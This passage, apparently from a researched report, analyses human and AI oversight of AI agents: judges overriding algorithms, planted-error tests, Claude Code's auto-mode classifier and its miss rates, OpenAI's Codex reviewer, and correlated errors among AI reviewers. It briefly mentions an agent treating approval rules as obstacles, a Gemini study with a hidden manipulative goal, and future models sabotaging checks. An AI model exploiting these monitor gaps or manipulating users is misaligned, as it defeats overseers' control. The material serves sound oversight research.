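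Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, and only on people without expertise. The manager, by contrast, knows her suppliers and can settle the question with one phone call.

### Officials who overrule an algorithm

Some judges have years of experience overruling an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large American city who see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release people before trial. A judge who releases few people will see few of them reoffend, so a fair comparison between judge and algorithm has to hold the release rate constant. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the study compares the results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

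Some of those defendants stayed in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have missed court or committed a crime if released. But cases go to judges more or less at random, and more lenient judges released similar people. The researchers used what those people did to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked those cases at random. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances, and they were less swayed by a recent shocking case.

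*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, warns that the sample included only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people. The result still shows how an average can mislead. The conclusion that judges add nothing would be wrong about those six, and a court that removed every judge's discretion would lose their contribution. The better judges had about as much experience as the others, so a court would have had to identify them by measuring their results, not by seniority.

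The hotline workers, the child-protection teams and the best judges all had useful information that the algorithm didn't have. An overseer who sees only what the assistant shows her is in a much weaker position. At the joinery, the equivalent information is the account number on file and the merchant's phone number.

### What a person adds to an automated check

The oversight null also depends on which other safeguards are in place. Counts from Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers give a rough estimate of how much a person would add to auto mode, Claude Code's automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused six of those, or about 5%. Requiring both approvals would therefore reduce the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

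Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would also have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check. They stopped fewer, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as well.

Six refusals refute the literal claim that a person would change nothing, but some may have been luck. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts, and testers who refused at that rate without recognising any danger would stop six or more of the 116 commands about 14% of the time. So the data don't firmly show that people used judgement on these commands, but they don't rule it out either, because the plausible range for the catch rate is about 2% to 11%.

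The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way if they worked alongside the check, which nobody tested. A developer who saw only a few selected prompts a day might read them more carefully than the testers did, or might relax, knowing software had already approved the command. To find out, researchers would have to assign some developers to the check alone and others to the check plus a person, then plant the same commands in both groups.

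The counts also don't show whether human review is worthwhile for the most serious actions, where stopping even 5% of the remaining errors might justify the cost.

### Does the assistant change people's judgement?

The null hypothesis that an algorithm's recommendations don't influence human decisions is often easy to reject. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that in borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30–40% more likely. One possible reason is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it.

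In Anthropic's experiment, professional analysts chose the agent's randomly selected favourite 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it only as often as expected by chance, so the result also refutes the null hypothesis.

Oversight depends on whether people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. Influence alone isn't necessarily bad, since good advice is supposed to change minds. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a test of this, using a method the researchers call "joint activity testing". They had 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rate their concern about ten real intensive-care patients from past records. Sometimes participants also saw an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care.

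Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The AI had trouble with some cases that participants found easy by themselves. Participants could have corrected these mistakes, but the wrong predictions led them to misjudge even the easy cases. Marking the relevant data on the patient's chart alongside the prediction made no significant difference.

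An overall average could hide cases where the AI makes people perform worse. Suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and improves people's performance by 60% in those, but worsens it by 110% in the other five. Performance still improves by about 51% on average. The researchers therefore want testers to report separately on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. That makes the test slower and more expensive than testing the AI alone.

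Google DeepMind tested the influence null on a larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and then divided the money again. Gemini had a hidden goal of promoting one of the funds. Other studies covered public policy and health supplements.

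Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and others talked to one with only the hidden goal. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the null hypothesis was that talking to the AI would have the same effect as reading slanted text.

Akbulut and colleagues measured two kinds of change in belief and two kinds of action, such as giving up part of a bonus. They found differences between the groups in eight of the 12 combinations of subject and measure. With 12 tests at the usual 5% level, about half of such studies would produce at least one false alarm even if the AI had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. The other four results don't show that the AI had no influence, because the researchers didn't set a margin and test for equivalence.

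One of the eight differences went the other way. In the health studies, people who talked to the version with only a hidden goal were less likely to become surer of their existing view than people who read the cards. A company that reported only "significant effects" would have hidden this.

The version instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its messages on public policy, and the other version did so in 8.8%, yet the two had similar effects on people's views about policy. Counting manipulative phrases in an assistant's output is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how the output affects its readers.

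The participants were paid to make choices in invented scenarios, and ordinary assistants aren't instructed to pursue a hidden goal. A test closer to the joinery's situation would leave the assistant's verdict, "ready to pay", out of a random half of the payment prompts and show the manager only the facts. If she approves more forgeries when she sees the verdict, the verdict is impairing her judgement.

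### Fake threats that look fake

Airports have used planted errors for years. Real bombs and guns rarely appear in baggage, so a system called threat image projection adds pictures of them to some of the X-ray images that security staff inspect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that staff at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats.

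That figure may overstate the screeners' performance. When 51 screeners examined a sample of the images, they rated 34% as unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for signs that an image is fake instead of looking for weapons.

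Screeners rated 65% of the images as unrealistic for loose items in trays but only 8% for bags, so better fakes are possible. An assistant's developer could base them on real mistakes and real fraud attempts, with the names and amounts changed.

Frequent fakes distort the result in another way, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. Airports want this effect, and they insert fake threats continually. But if a firm planted errors for one week and then stopped, the manager's catch rate that week would probably be higher than her usual rate.

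People can also game the test. If a firm rewards them for their catch rates, some will refuse anything that looks doubtful, and colleagues will warn each other when a test is under way.

The test is also a form of surveillance. Under EU rules, airport screeners who miss too many fake threats must retrain and pass an exam before they can return to work. That may be reasonable for people whose job is to find weapons, but an office manager might resent fake invoices from her employer. A firm that disciplined managers for missing two out of 14 errors would also often punish good overseers, because a manager who catches 90% of errors would miss two or more about 42% of the time.

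It would be fairer to tell staff that tests happen, show them each result promptly, and use the results to improve the prompts and the workload before blaming anyone. The tests should also collect as little data as possible. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze and physiological signals for research, but an employer only needs to know whether the person approved the request.

None of these designs can cover rare disasters. If something ruinous happens once in 100,000 payments, a trial with 6,000 payments will almost certainly not include it. Planted errors can imitate a rare disaster, but only one that somebody has thought of. The nurse study accepts that no test before deployment can cover everything, and warns against simply fixing each failure a test reveals. It recommends putting more effort into helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody expected.

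### Should the law require a test?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective oversight, but it doesn't specify an experiment to show that the oversight works. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, called for randomised controlled trials among the checks high-risk systems must pass. If a trial found that human oversight couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody could use the system in that form. In an earlier experiment by the same author, people didn't learn to ignore a bad algorithm's advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

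*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such trials with checklists. An auditor can quickly tick "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received training", but a system could pass every item while its overseers catch none of its errors. A trial measures how many errors they catch, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat a trial, since a new model or a new overseer could change the result.

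Some goals are hard to test because people disagree about what counts as an error. They can agree that an invoice is forged but not on what makes a ranking of job applicants fair, so there may be no agreed list of errors to plant. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by requiring a trial when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They also worry about small businesses, which can't afford a compliance department.

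Many countries already require planted errors in airport security. For assistants, it would make sense to put most of the duty on developers. At a rate of one planted error per 50 payments, a developer with 1,000 customers like the joinery could plant 59 errors in two days, while the joinery alone would need more than five years. The results would describe the average customer rather than this manager, but they would show whether the prompt works for anybody. Somebody other than the developer should choose the errors, because the developer would benefit from errors that are easy to catch.

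## Using AI to check AI

If the office manager catches few of the planted errors, the joinery can improve her prompts and workload, or it can give the routine checks to a second AI system. An AI reviewer is a model that examines an assistant's proposed actions and either decides whether to allow them or advises a person who decides.

One argument for AI reviewers is that they are consistent. Claude Code's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, and it didn't get worse in long sessions. Another argument is that a reviewer has a different job from the assistant. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. Developers train the agent to finish tasks, so it is under pressure to treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while the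 reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how AI review leads to fewer interruptions, using 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without asking for approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the AI reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI describes this arrangement in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

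### Filtering, advising and deciding

An AI reviewer can filter what people see, help them judge it, or decide alone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a filter that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, once built. A small model approved the routine 90% of his agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and that a filter flags nine of them along with 100 safe ones. The manager now reads 109 requests, and one in 12 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000, so she should miss a smaller share. But if she catches 60% of the nine, she stops only five or six, while software that blocked everything it flagged would have stopped all nine. She mostly keeps safe requests from being blocked, and she never sees the tenth dangerous one.

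An AI adviser leaves every decision to a person. OpenAI has built one that comments on proposed code changes, and found that it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the change. Of the ways to use AI to check AI, advice saves the least time, and it works only if people use it to sharpen their own judgement rather than replace it.

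An AI reviewer that decides alone saves the most time, but nobody sees its mistakes until the damage appears. Some products combine this approach with human review, such as Claude Code's auto mode, which decides most cases alone and sends a few to the user.

### How auto mode works

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent take many actions without review by the classifier. The agent can read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, where version control can keep the old copies. The classifier, itself a Claude model, reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and the use of outside tools.

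Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read, so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to approve something. But this also means the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123", it may have looked the number up or made it up. The joinery's payment would pose the same problem, because the classifier would have the manager's instructions and an account number, but not the forged email or the supplier's file with the old number.

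The review starts with a quick yes-or-no pass that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass then reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of them, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But the second pass let through more of the actions that went beyond what users wanted, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

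By default, the classifier blocks actions that:

- destroy data or send it outside the organisation
- weaken security, for instance by turning off logs
- rely on something the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source
- skip a required review or interfere with other people's work

A user's request can authorise some of these actions, but the classifier is instructed to read requests narrowly. For example, "Clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting the shared copies of a project's branches. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Similarly, the joinery's manager had lifted the €500 cap for the timber merchant's invoice, and a reviewer could easily take that as permission to pay whatever account the assistant had found.

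When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Users can also write rules that always require a prompt, and Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. If a server-side review returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

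The classifier's instructions forbid it to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. Some people who use auto mode every day still keep certain decisions for themselves. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when an agent works on live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. The joinery could treat payments to new accounts the same way.

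### What happened in real sessions

Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could explain that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996²⁶). Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to know how many were dangerous.

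Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for severity of harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7, roughly the level of deleting rows from a live database.

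This selection matters because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, each mode would have 63 seriously harmful sessions, and auto mode would be no safer. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often if they run longer and do more. If they are flagged less often, auto mode's advantage is larger than it looks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates.

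Because users chose their own mode, manual sessions may also involve more work on live systems, like the Gusto engineer's, where serious harm is easier to cause. Any harm left in auto mode got past the classifier, and a grader built on a similar model may make the same mistake and score that harm as minor, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. A fairer test would randomly assign similar work to each mode and have people grade a sample from both.

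### Shared blind spots

The possibility that a grader and a classifier make the same mistakes is part of a wider objection to AI reviewers. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second check adds nothing and 10% get through. In between, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

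where p is each check's miss rate and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured such correlations on questions like whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The correlation was 0.60 between a Claude model and a Gemini model, and 0.41 between people and a model. The questions were much harder than a 10% error rate implies, so the middle rows of the table are only a rough guide.

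| Relation between the two checks' errors | Dangerous actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% |
| As similar as a person's and a model's | 4.7% |
| As similar as two models' | 6.4% |
| Identical | 10.0% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined shared mistakes across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions or wrong answers that would tempt anybody. But agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even when they came from different developers.

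Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. The markers overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer they would have given too. The effect was often strongest for models from the marker's own developer, which is a concern when a Claude model reviews a Claude agent.

Better reviewers can still be worth having even if their errors become more correlated. If the miss rate of each of two checks fell from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of errors that both missed would fall from 6.4% to about 4%. If their misses were independent, the same improvement in miss rates would cut that share by three-quarters, from 1% to 0.25%.

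Catalini and colleagues worry that AI reviewers create false confidence. In their model, AI checks cost less as computing grows, so firms check more tasks and the share of work that gets checked looks healthy. But if the reviewer has the same flaws as the agent it checks, the work can drift away from what people want while that share stays the same. Catalini and colleagues assume that this effect is large but don't estimate it.

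Using a reviewer from another developer should help, though perhaps not by much. Kim and colleagues studied two leaderboards and found that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points on one and seven on the other. Giving the reviewer different information may help more. If the joinery's assistant and its reviewer both read the forged email, both may treat it as genuine. A simple rule that compares the account number with the one on file avoids that risk because it doesn't process emails.

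### Where people still do better

A person is another kind of check, with different blind spots from an AI's. Human-AI complementarity means that people and AI do better together than either does alone. This is possible only if people are right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and average scores don't show how many such cases there are.

Shi and colleagues compared paid raters with a Claude model on 3,957 questions. The raters' majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and the model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions the raters were right and the model was wrong, so somebody who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78%. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for models, so people would probably have fewer chances to correct the model in ordinary work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested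 GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and found that people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions.

The deception tasks in that study suggest that people are better at noticing social engineering, in which someone manipulates a person into giving up information or money, and warning signs familiar from everyday fraud. The AI was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. People tend to be suspicious when a merchant changes banks just before a large payment. The manager also knows things that the raters couldn't, such as which invoices are in dispute.

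The most obvious way to divide cases between people and an AI is to give people the ones where the AI is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences that needed fact-checking (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). The AI was right 87.7% of the time overall but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. People got 71.3% of those right, and giving them those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences.

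This worked because the AI was usually less confident when it was wrong. On the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all their tasks, routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

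Routing cases by the AI's confidence would not catch the forged email either, because the joinery's assistant was confident that it was genuine. Routing by type of case, such as sending every new account number to the manager, avoids that problem. But when Shi and colleagues had a model route questions by their content, it picked up more of the cases where people could correct the AI and also overrode more answers that the AI had got right.

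### Does AI help people find errors?

Routing determines who judges a case, but the person who gets it may also see the AI's work. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they had help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations, without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| The AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 |
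| The AI's three likeliest answers, with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| The task in small parts, most with an answer filled in (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The last column matters most for oversight. Neither of the gains there is distinguishable from chance, and the losses are large. Without help, raters in the newest study were right on 36.7% of the questions that the Claude model got wrong. When shown the model's three most likely answers, they were right on only 20.6%. Their success at recognising unsafe agent plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one task and 16% on another.

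Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign raters to the different kinds of help, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. But results from Google DeepMind, where separate groups tried nine kinds of help, support the same conclusion. People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Of the nine, only search results with selected quotations helped when the AI was right without doing detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding that evidence to the routing raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, though some of those raters had practised in earlier rounds. These results are another reason for the joinery's payment prompts to show the facts and leave out the verdict.

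### As the AI improves

The gain from routing depends on how many cases people judge better than the AI, and by how much. At Google DeepMind, people judged 14.6% of the sentences and beat the AI on them by 10.8 percentage points, which gives the overall gain of 1.6 points. If a better model left people only 2% of the sentences, with the same lead, the gain would be about 0.2 points. At some point, accepting all the AI's answers would produce fewer mistakes than routing some cases to people, although a person might still be worth having to catch the few mistakes that would do the most harm.

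As the cases that people handle better than the AI become rarer, the remaining work also gets harder. People get less practice and are more likely to overlook the cases that matter, and a router has to find these rare cases among many more that the AI handles better.

People can improve too. The unaided accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds of experiments. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers call complementarity a "moving target". A firm that decided how to divide the work only once, when it bought the AI reviewer, would soon send people the wrong cases or give them the wrong help.

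### What is left for people to do

One view is that people should set goals, limits and values, and let AI check the details. Garner Health has moved some way towards this. Its agents follow a standard series of steps and pause for a person only when they need information they can't find. Trębacz and colleagues hope people will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, though they say this isn't possible yet.

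Jain and colleagues give a reason why people would stay at the top of this arrangement even if AI became better than them at every check. Human values change, and people are the source of information about them. Even if a model could predict what people would say, somebody would still have to ask them to find out whether the predictions were right, and ask again as their views changed.

The weakness of this view is that a limit's effect depends on how the reviewer interprets it. Most of auto mode's misses were errors of interpretation. A manager who no longer understands the details can write "never pay an unverified account" and not discover that the reviewer counts an email as verification.

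The other view is that people need enough direct understanding to challenge the AI reviewers as well. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" in which people set the intent, machines do the work, and experts then search for hidden faults and accept liability for the result. Jain and colleagues add that future models might sabotage the checks they carry out, so people shouldn't fully trust AI reviewers without better ways to monitor them.

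Keeping that understanding takes time and regular practice, which firms have reasons to cut. In some fields it may become impossible because no person will be able to follow the work. Shi and colleagues suggest having AI produce evidence, tests or small pieces that people can verify, so that they can judge an answer they couldn't have produced themselves. Nobody has yet shown how far this approach can work, and their attempt to divide tasks into parts made people worse at correcting the AI.

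The two views are easier to combine in a small firm than in a laboratory. The joinery's manager could set the limits, leave routine approvals to a reviewer, and each week check five approved payments against the bank statement and the supplier's file without using AI. If one in 100 approved payments were bad, a year of these checks would have a 93% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁶⁰). If one in 1,000 were bad, the chance would be 23%, so she would still need to phone the supplier whenever an account number changed.
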